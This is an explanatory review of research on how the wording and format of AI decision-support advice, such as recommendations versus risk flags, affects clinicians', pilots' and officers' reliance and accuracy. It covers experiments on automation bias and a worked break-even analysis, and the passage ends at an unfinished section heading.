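# How the framing of AI recommendations shapes high-stakes human choices

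## What it means to frame advice, and how the effect is measured

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who is free to accept or reject the advice. Hospitals use such systems to read scans and predict which patients will fall dangerously ill, and armed forces use them in air defence. The operator is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision, such as a clinician, pilot, officer or intelligence analyst. Research on how operators use machine advice began in aviation, and a large part of it now comes from medicine, where the advice usually comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Much of that research is about how good the advice is, and a smaller part is about what difference its appearance on the screen makes.

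Someone calls a crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency. The person handling the call can send medical help or the police, and a language model has classified the man as a risk based on a summary of the call. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) presented the same model output to participants in two ways. Some read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

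The two sentences differ in their frame, meaning the form in which advice reaches the operator rather than the prediction or judgement behind it. The frame includes the wording, whether a confidence figure is shown, where an option appears in a list, and any reasons given. This is close to what the political scientist Druckman (2001) calls a frame in communication, meaning the words, images and presentation styles that a speaker uses. Psychologists often use "frame" to mean how the listener understands a situation, but a designer controls only what is on the screen.

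### Rewording and selection

A designer can change a frame by rewording the same information or by choosing different information to display. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a reference entry on framing research, distinguishes equivalence frames, which are logically equivalent but phrased differently, from emphasis frames, which highlight different aspects of an issue.

The classic experiments test the effect of rewording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of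 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, so people tend to choose the certain option. For the same reason, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, so people tend to choose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw this reversal in students, university faculty and physicians.

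McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, took the question closer to the clinic. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the period after the operation. Others read that 10 die during surgery or soon after it. Radiation kills nobody during treatment but leaves fewer people alive after five years, 22 against 34. In a later review of this work, Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% preferred radiation when the figures counted survivors and 44% when they counted deaths. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. (The physicians were choosing for themselves as imaginary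 patients, which is some distance from recommending a treatment to someone else.)

The same experiment also varied the selection of information. Some participants learned which treatment was surgery and which was radiation, while others saw only the outcome figures. More participants favored surgery when it was named. The name adds information because it lets people draw on everything else they believe about surgery, and they may be right to do so.

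The difference between rewording and selection affects how to interpret experiments on AI advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told one group of students that a system was "80% correct" and another that it was "20% wrong". This is rewording, so any difference in the groups' decisions must come from the form. Adding a confidence figure to bare advice is selection. If decisions improve, the cause may be the format or the extra information. Both results are useful to a designer, but only a rewording experiment isolates the effect of form.

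Researchers disagree about whether people who respond to rewording are making a mistake. The traditional view is that they are, because it violates what Tversky and Kahneman call invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should produce the same preference. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, the speaker's choice between them can tell the listener something. A surgeon who mentions the 90 survivors rather than the 10 deaths may be letting the patient know that she favours the operation. In their view, a changed decision is a mistake only if the choice of wording conveys nothing relevant. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering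 differently to different frames, and that hearing the arguments for and against invariance hardly changes their minds.

The objection is a good one for human speakers but weaker for software. If a vendor fixed the wording of an alert months ago and every alert carries it, an operator who reads special urgency into "call the police" is mistaken, though the same inference would be sensible if a colleague had said it. If the designers reserve the stronger wording for the stronger cases, the operator is picking up a real signal. In the crisis-line sentences, an operator who knew that the flag and the recommendation always went together could translate one into the other, while an operator who did not know might reasonably take the recommendation to mean more. For high-stakes decisions, it is perhaps best to set aside whether the operator is rational and ask whether a frame leads to better or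 worse decisions, which requires a way of counting them.

### Reliance, and two ways for it to go wrong

Reliance means acting on the system's advice. It is a fact about behaviour, and it can be excessive or deficient.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated system. It can lead an operator to act wrongly on the system's advice, which is called an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, which is called an error of omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses these standard terms and illustrates errors of commission with an example from the US Army's Patriot missile system. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no advice on the screen to agree or disagree with. A frame designed to make alerts more noticeable may encourage these errors by leading operators to assume that no alert means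 no danger.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, lists both it and automation bias as dangers to the partnership between reader and software. But an operator may also reject good advice after misreading the case or getting poor advice from the same system earlier. To show aversion, a researcher therefore needs a comparison, such as the same advice under a human name. Without one, it is safer to call the rejection under-reliance.

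It can cause large losses in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Physicians with the model scored a median of 76% and physicians without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians who used the model thus gained little of its advantage. The trial did not measure why, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions or prompted the model poorly.

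Appropriate reliance lies between the two faults and means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. High overall accuracy can hide a failure to do this. An operator who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without having told good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They would not call such an operator's reliance appropriate, however good the results, because the operator is merely complying.

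It would be much easier to ask operators how far they trust the system, and many researchers do, but people can rely on a system more or less than they trust it. They may distrust a system and use it because they have no alternative, or give high ratings to a system that happens to agree with them. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts thought less of advice from a machine, yet made about as many errors as non-experts when that advice was wrong. A trust rating also covers the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance has to be judged case by case. Two radiologists could both rate their trust at seven out of ten, even if one followed all the bad advice and the other followed none of it.

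### The standard experiment

In the usual design, the operator studies a case, records a judgement, sees the advice, and then records a final judgement. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor system, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it. To test a frame, the researcher randomly assigns operators to different presentations of the same advice on the same cases, and makes sure that some of the advice is wrong.

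The advice is either right or wrong, and the operator's final decision either agrees with it or doesn't, so every decision falls into one of four categories. In an invented example, an operator judges 100 cases with two possible answers each and would get 75 right alone. The AI gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of the operator's. Before seeing the advice, the operator disagrees with the AI in 35 cases: 20 where the AI is right and 15 where it is wrong. The operator then switches to the AI's answer in one of every five disagreements, regardless of who is right.

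| | Final judgement matches the advice | Final judgement goes against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 64 | Under-reliance: 16 |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 8 | Appropriate reliance: 12 |

The operator finishes with 76 correct answers, one more than alone. Four wrong answers became right and three right answers became wrong.

The final judgement matches the advice in 72 of 100 cases, but in 65 of those the operator had already reached the same answer before seeing the advice. The switching rate, the share of decisions that the operator changes after seeing the advice, is only 7%. Without a record of the first judgement, a researcher could not distinguish switching from earlier agreement and might read all 72 matches as reliance. In 5 of the 8 cases labelled "over-reliance" in the table, the operator had made the same mistake as the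 AI before seeing its advice.

For this reason some researchers use two finer measures, both limited to cases where the operator and the AI initially disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often an operator who started out wrong and received correct advice adopted it, here in 4 of 20 cases, or 20%. Relative self-reliance is how often an operator who started out right and received wrong advice rejected it, here in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 10 report the first measure and 9 report the second. A perfect operator would score 100% on both. The invented operator's scores add up to exactly 100%, which means that they follow good and bad advice equally often. A sum above 100% is evidence that the operator can tell good advice from bad.

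Asking people to record a judgement before they see the advice may change how they treat it, and in many real settings the advice is there from the start. To copy those settings, researchers need to measure unaided judgement another way, such as with a separate group or an earlier round without the system. For research on high-stakes decisions, the choice of participants is a greater concern. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI. Studies of professionals doing their own work are scarcer and usually smaller.

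### How much wrong advice can cost

In one of the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. There was no working AI, and the researchers chose the suggested categories themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

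| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the research, reports that the very experienced readers had more than 15 years of practice on average. They still got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Readers with different levels of experience differed most clearly when the false suggestion was too alarming. By the researchers' measure of bias, inexperienced readers leaned towards such suggestions more than three times as strongly as very experienced ones.

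These numbers are striking but easy to overinterpret. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The comparison is also between right and wrong advice, without a no-advice baseline. The gap of 59.9 points therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the two percentages aren't enough to separate them. The experiment establishes that the suggestions greatly influenced radiologists, but not how much damage the wrong ones did.

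*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include an unaided round. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader catches, fell from 71% to 39%. This 32-point drop measures errors of omission, in which readers miss a cancer because no prompt appears. On the 14 false alarms, which were healthy images that the AI had marked as suspicious, readers improved from 21% correct alone to 39% with the AI. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The unaided round always came first, so seeing the cases a second time could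 explain part of either change, but it is hard to see how a second look would make readers miss more cancers.

False alarms do sway people in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI wrongly marked a spot, the number of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation published in October 2026, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady. Experience seems to protect readers, but the mammography results are a reason not to count on it.

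### A test for frames

Most frames that make good advice more persuasive will also make bad advice more persuasive. Judging a frame requires weighing the gain from good advice against the loss from bad advice, and the balance depends on how often the AI is right.

Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Compared with some alternative, which may be another frame or no advice at all, the frame adds g percentage points to the operator's accuracy when the AI is right, and takes away l points when the AI is wrong. The right cases contribute q·g and the wrong cases cost (1 − q)·l, so the net effect on accuracy is

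q·g − (1 − q)·l.

Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even accuracy, l/(g + l). The frame helps when q is above this value and does harm when it is below.

Suppose g is 5 and l is 15. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the frame gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and loses 0.2 × 15 = 3, so accuracy rises by 1 point. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the gain is 3.5 and the loss is 4.5, so accuracy drops by 1 point. The frame breaks even when the AI is right 15/20, or 75%, of the time.

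For the invented operator above, four corrected answers among 80 cases of right advice make g 5 points, and three spoiled answers among 20 cases of wrong advice make l 15 points. The break-even point equals the operator's unaided accuracy of 75% for a general reason. Suppose that a frame makes operators accept the advice in an extra share s of disagreements, regardless of who is right, and that operators alone are right in a share h of cases. With two possible answers and independent errors, g is s·(1 − h) and l is s·h, so the break-even point, l/(g + l), equals h. A frame that merely makes people more compliant therefore improves accuracy only if the machine is more accurate than they are, however large the frame's effect on compliance. To do better, a frame has to help operators tell good advice from bad, so that g rises faster than l.

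The test also requires the readers' accuracy without AI, which is missing from the mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues. For very experienced readers, g and l add up to 36.8. If those readers would have scored 70% alone on both sets of images, then g is 12.3, l is 24.5 and break-even is at 0.67. If they would have scored 60%, g is 22.3, l is 14.5 and break-even falls to 0.39. The data therefore can't show whether the system has to be fairly accurate to be worth having or could be wrong more often than right and still be worth having.

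Values of g and l measured in the laboratory may not hold in a hospital ward or command post. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to analyze. Operators who see an error in every third case may grow warier than those who see one in every hundred, so l, the loss per error, could be larger in practice than in the experiment. q has to come from the place where the system will run. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone outside the company evaluated it. When outside researchers did, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

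The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true when the stakes are high. Let a be the harm from each error that right advice prevents, and b the harm from each error that wrong advice causes. The break-even point becomes b·l/(a·g + b·l). Suppose g is still 5, l is still 15, and missing a cancer is three times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. If the AI advises that a scan is clear, following right advice prevents a needless recall and following wrong advice misses a cancer, so a is 1 and b is 3. The break-even point rises to 45/50, or 0.9. If the AI advises recall, a is 3 and b is 1, and the break-even point falls to 15/30, or 0.5. An AI that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of advice would therefore justify the more forceful frame for "recall" but not for "clear".

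Even with a system as poor as the sepsis model, a forceful frame could do more good than harm if a missed case of sepsis were judged much worse than a needless work-up. If g and l were again 5 and 15 for its alerts, and 12% of the alerts were correct, the frame would break even at a ratio of 22 to 1. Some physicians might accept that ratio, but whether they should can't be settled by experiments on framing.

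## Telling the operator what to do versus describing the situation

One message about the man in crisis, "you should call for police help," is prescriptive advice, which names an action to take. The other, "flagged for risk of violence," is descriptive advice, which reports a state or risk and leaves the action to the operator. Aviation researchers call screens that show prescriptive advice command displays and screens that show descriptive advice status displays, and they were comparing the two by 1990.

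Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison define the terms slightly differently in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. In their definitions, a command display gives an instruction without the reasons, and a status display includes the reasons. But a designer can choose separately whether to name an action and whether to give reasons. A screen can name an action and list the evidence for it, or report an 80% risk and give no grounds. Classifying displays only by whether they name an action is cleaner, but some experiments changed both at once, which makes their results harder to interpret.

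### Hard cases

One way to tell a description from an instruction is to ask whether an operator could fully believe the advice and still reasonably do something else. An operator who accepts that a man is at risk of violence can still send medical help, perhaps because a nurse who knows him is nearby. But if the operator accepts that they should call the police, they can't send medical help instead without contradicting themselves.

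A risk score only describes the situation until someone attaches a threshold to it. If a hospital's protocol requires a transfer to intensive care whenever the predicted risk exceeds 60%, a score of 70% is in effect an instruction, even though a hospital without that protocol may use the same software. Adam and colleagues give the example of pretrial release, where some systems map risk scores to recommended actions. Removing recommendations from the software's display therefore achieves little if the institution's own rules specify what to do at each score.

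A red alert is harder to classify as prescriptive or descriptive. Unlike a bare number, the colour shows that somebody has judged the value serious. The alert directs a nurse to a patient but doesn't specify what to do at the bedside. It is therefore prescriptive for the decision about where to look and descriptive for the decision about treatment, so it makes sense to classify advice only in relation to a particular decision.

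The hardest case is a flag that everyone knows implies one action, as in the crisis-line experiment. Its instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and otherwise to send medical help. A participant who believed the flag therefore had only one option, so by the test above, the flag differed from a recommendation only in wording. The two still led to different decisions, as the results below show, so the wording itself had an effect.

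### Pilots and wrong advice

In an early experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave participants an aircraft identification task and divided them into four groups. One group had no aid, one saw status information, one saw a recommendation and one saw both. The aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, performance suffered least in the group that saw only status information.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made this comparison with pilots handling in-flight icing. Ice on the wings calls for different handling from ice on the tailplane, and the pilot may have little time to work out which it is. Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, and another had a status display that identified the icing condition. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences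 of Automated Decision Aids* that the third group's command display identified the condition and also recommended a response.

Both displays improved the pilots' handling when they were right but made it worse than the unaided group's when they were wrong. Wrong information did more harm with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots followed wrong advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The command display showed the status information as well as an instruction, so missing information about the aircraft's state can't explain the extra harm. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on command-and-control decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when it named a specific best option.

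Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This conclusion follows if both displays help equally when the aid is right. If the command display helps more, that extra benefit could outweigh the extra harm it does when the aid is wrong. The study had nine pilots per group, too few to rule out a modest difference in benefit.

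An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested what happens when a situation falls outside what the software can handle. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight helicopter pilots fly a simulator between waypoints while avoiding bad weather and saving fuel. Every pilot used three displays:

- The baseline display showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather.
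- The advisory display added one recommended route, the shortest safe path with a single turn.
- The constraint-based display showed every safe turning point and how much distance each would add, and the pilot chose among them.

The advisory and constraint-based displays used the same calculation, which considered only routes with one turn. On one course, the best route had two turns and passed between two storms. On another, a new storm appeared on the pilots' screen, but the calculation left it out.

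| Optimal decisions | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two storms | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New storm | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

After correction for the number of tests, the difference for the gap is statistically significant, but the smaller one for the new storm is not. The advisory display also had a benefit on the course without a new storm. Pilots using it never wrongly expected their fuel to last to the end, while they made this mistake four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one.

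The pilots liked the advisory display best even though it led to the worst decisions, so their preferences would have been a poor guide for a designer choosing between the displays. Their preference was clearest when the new storm had made the advisory display's route visibly wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the pilots valued its convenience, or didn't notice that their decisions had become worse.

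### The Vincennes and the Navy's displays

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. As it approached, the captain asked for an update on it, using its computer-generated track number, 4474. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the airliner was climbing. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's computer had given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, so the answer described the jet.

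The system's advice was descriptive, and no computer had recommended firing. The crew still misread the situation, partly because the description was so hard to use. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported at the time that the large screens the captain was probably watching did not show speed or altitude. When the inquiry's findings came out, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the devices that display critical information on approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

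The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that the programme was also a response to the attack on the USS Stark, whose commander had held fire because he believed an approaching aircraft was harmless. A display that only made officers slower to shoot would have helped on the Vincennes but not on the Stark.

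The TADMUS designers chose status displays, citing Crocoll and Coury on why officers need to be able to check a recommendation when the consequences are severe. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude, speed and range over time, so officers could see whether it was climbing without having to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. A third, a hybrid, showed preplanned actions, such as jamming the aircraft's radar, as bars on a distance scale, with a moving pointer to show when the aircraft came within range for each. Hutchins and colleagues treat the named action as command information and the pointer as the reason for it.

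*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with the new displays and two with only its existing equipment. With the new displays, the teams identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the dangerous aircraft may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim their radar at more aircraft, both of which can provoke the other side.

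These results show that better description helps expert officers under pressure. They can't show whether description is better than instruction, because no team used a command display. Morrison and colleagues also lacked the resources to test the panels separately, so the hybrid panel may have produced part of the gain. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith outlined a follow-up that would combine the displays with training and again compare them with existing equipment.

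### Flags and recommendations on a crisis line

Adam and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that compared the two forms directly. The participants, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise, each read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental health emergency. For each participant, the researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

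A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without AI. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the biased version to suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The unbiased version suggested the police equally often regardless of race or religion. Some participants received the advice from each version as a recommendation, and others received it as a flag. This made four more groups of clinicians and four of non-experts, each with 79 to 114 people.

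The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two situations. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a participant calls the police for 40% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 implies about 51% for African-American men. The first set of results compares the odds of calling the police for one group of men with the odds for another, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

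| | No AI | Unbiased, recommendation | Biased, recommendation | Unbiased, flag | Biased, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
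| Non-experts: African-American vs Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Only the biased recommendations produced a significant disparity, and they did so in all four comparisons. Clinical training gave little protection. Participants without AI showed no significant bias, but the summaries stated race and religion so openly that they may have taken care to avoid it. A subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed more bias.

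The second set of results measures adherence as the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, relative to the odds when the model suggested medical help.

| | Unbiased, recommendation | Biased, recommendation | Unbiased, flag | Biased, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

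Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. But the flags also weakened adherence to the unbiased model. If a clinician calls the police 40% of the time when the model suggests medical help, an unbiased recommendation to call the police would raise that to about 65%, while an unbiased flag would raise it to only about 51%. Neither flag had a detectable effect on non-experts, who avoided the biased model's influence by more or less ignoring the AI and would have ignored a good model too.

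The study's design may explain part of the weakening. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the recommendation groups read a sentence recommending it, while those in the flag groups saw no flag. The study therefore measured adherence to recommendations by comparing two opposing messages, but adherence to flags by comparing a flag with no flag. The second comparison would probably show a smaller difference even if people took every flag seriously. A fairer design would have shown the flag groups a descriptive message, such as "our model found no sign of violence", when the model favoured medical help.

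The experiment measured whether participants treated groups of men differently and whether they agreed with the model, but it did not score their decisions as right or wrong. Using a flag to remove a racial disparity is valuable, but these figures don't measure whether more of the men got the help they needed.

### What a description can cost in practice

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies at a Dutch hospital that measured patient outcomes. They used a model that predicts a surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. In a randomised trial with 79 physicians and more than 12,000 patients, about half of the physicians saw each patient's predicted risk on the screen throughout the operation, with no recommendation. These physicians gave more preventive drugs than their colleagues did, but their patients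 were no less likely to be sick.

The researchers then reintroduced the model and added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk. This time, physicians changed their prescribing substantially, and fewer patients had nausea and vomiting. In interviews and a survey after the earlier trial, physicians had said that a probability alone took a lot of effort to use, especially when they normally decided by intuition and had more pressing concerns.

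The second study compared periods before and after the change, without randomisation. Of its 42 physicians, 34 had taken part in the trial and knew its results, which may have made them readier to prescribe. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation is the most likely cause, because both prescribing and outcomes changed in line with patients' predicted risk. An instruction could well have helped some patients whose physicians received only an accurate description. However, physicians may give nausea low priority during an operation, and they might do more with a bare probability of something they already worried about.

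### Better reasoning or weaker influence?

The usual explanation for the advantage of status displays is that they fit the order in which people think. Without an aid, an operator looks at the evidence, works out what is happening and then chooses an action. A command supplies the action first, so to check it the operator has to work backwards, asking what situation would justify the action and whether the evidence fits that situation. Hutchins and colleagues take this idea from Andre and Wickens (1992). In their naval example, an officer told to engage an aircraft would want to list the reasons before giving the order. The officer can skip this step, however, because the command already supplies the action. A description of the situation leaves the operator to work out at least what to do next.

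A simpler explanation is that descriptions influence people less than instructions do. People who give advice less weight are harmed less when it is wrong and benefit less when it is right. If weaker influence is the only difference, descriptive advice should reduce the harm and the benefit by the same proportion, whereas if the reasoning explanation is correct, the harm should fall by a larger proportion than the benefit.

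The results for the gap between the storms fit the reasoning explanation. Six of eight pilots missed the gap when they had a ready-made route, but all eight found it without one, which suggests that the route had led them to stop looking. Friesen and colleagues inferred the skipped steps from the pilots' choices and the design of the displays, and did not track where the pilots looked. The results for the new storm fit less well. The recommended route ran straight through bad weather and the pilots knew it was wrong, so they had checked the advice and rejected it. Half of them still flew round the storm on the side that the route had suggested. A command can apparently influence a decision even after the operator has found the mistake.

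The crisis-line data give only weak evidence that flags help clinicians reason better than recommendations do. The best evidence is that clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones, while they followed both kinds of recommendation about equally. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the difference between the two flag results at the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05). The proper test is whether clinicians distinguished between biased and unbiased advice more with flags than with recommendations, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). Adam and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that clinicians found the biased model excessive because it suggested calling the police more often overall.

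Manzey and colleagues found no advantage in only describing the situation. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed the actions to take, and a third carried out the actions once the student approved. A control group worked without an aid. Automation bias appeared to a similar degree with all three aids, although the researchers had expected more of it with the more automated ones.

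This may be another case of a flag that implies one action. All three aids gave a diagnosis, and a student who accepted it mainly had to choose the matching repair from a menu, so a wrong diagnosis would be as bad as a wrong command. This fits the reasoning explanation, since a description can only prompt thought if it leaves something to decide. But the reasoning explanation doesn't account for the crisis-line results, where the flag left almost nothing to decide and still had much less influence than the recommendation. Weaker influence seems to explain those results better.

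### Evidence without a recommendation

If operators reason poorly from a conclusion, a designer could withhold it and help them weigh the evidence. The TADMUS panel that showed arguments for and against a threat was an early step toward this, although the system still showed its own assessment. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed going further with evaluative AI, also called hypothesis-driven support. The system lets the operator explore how the evidence bears on competing hypotheses but recommends none of them.

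Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* with 290 lay people in Britain. They saw sets of 16 words, some included to mislead them, and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI, one got a yes-or-no recommendation, and one could explore evidence and uncertainty without any recommendation. A fourth group got a recommendation with an explanation, and a fifth got a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

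The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish a real signal from noise from how much evidence they demand before they say yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a participant accepts and F the share of false ones. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and criterion c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

A participant who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. One who accepts 90% of real themes and 34% of false ones has the same d′, but a c of about −0.4. The second participant tells real themes from false ones equally well but needs less evidence to accept a theme, and so accepts more false themes and misses fewer real ones.

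If withholding the recommendation made people reason better, d′ should have been higher in the hypothesis-driven group. Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the designs in d′ or overall accuracy, although d′ improved most with practice in that group. Compared with no AI, the criterion fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and explanation. In the hypothesis-driven group, it did not differ significantly from that of unaided participants. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but knowledge made no difference to the criterion.

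Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because accuracy alone would not reveal it. Whether the shift is harmful depends on where people start. The unaided participants were strict, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. This was an improvement if real and false themes were about equally common and both kinds of error were equally serious. In a forensic investigation, where a false match may implicate an innocent person, the stricter standard could be better.

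Hypothesis-driven support was also the slowest design, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. An intelligence analyst can often spare the extra 20 seconds, but an air-defence crew may not be able to.

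## What the operator is told about the adviser

The operator usually knows something about the source of the advice before seeing it. The operator may have learned the system's error rate in training, the screen may show how much testing the system has had, and the operator almost always knows whether the adviser is a machine or a person. This information is part of the frame because it can change while the advice on each case stays the same.

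A label about the adviser, unlike a confidence figure that varies by case, is always the same, so the operator can't use it to identify which advice to doubt. It can still help by bringing the operator's overall reliance closer to what the system's accuracy justifies, or by prompting the operator to check the advice against the evidence.

### The track record

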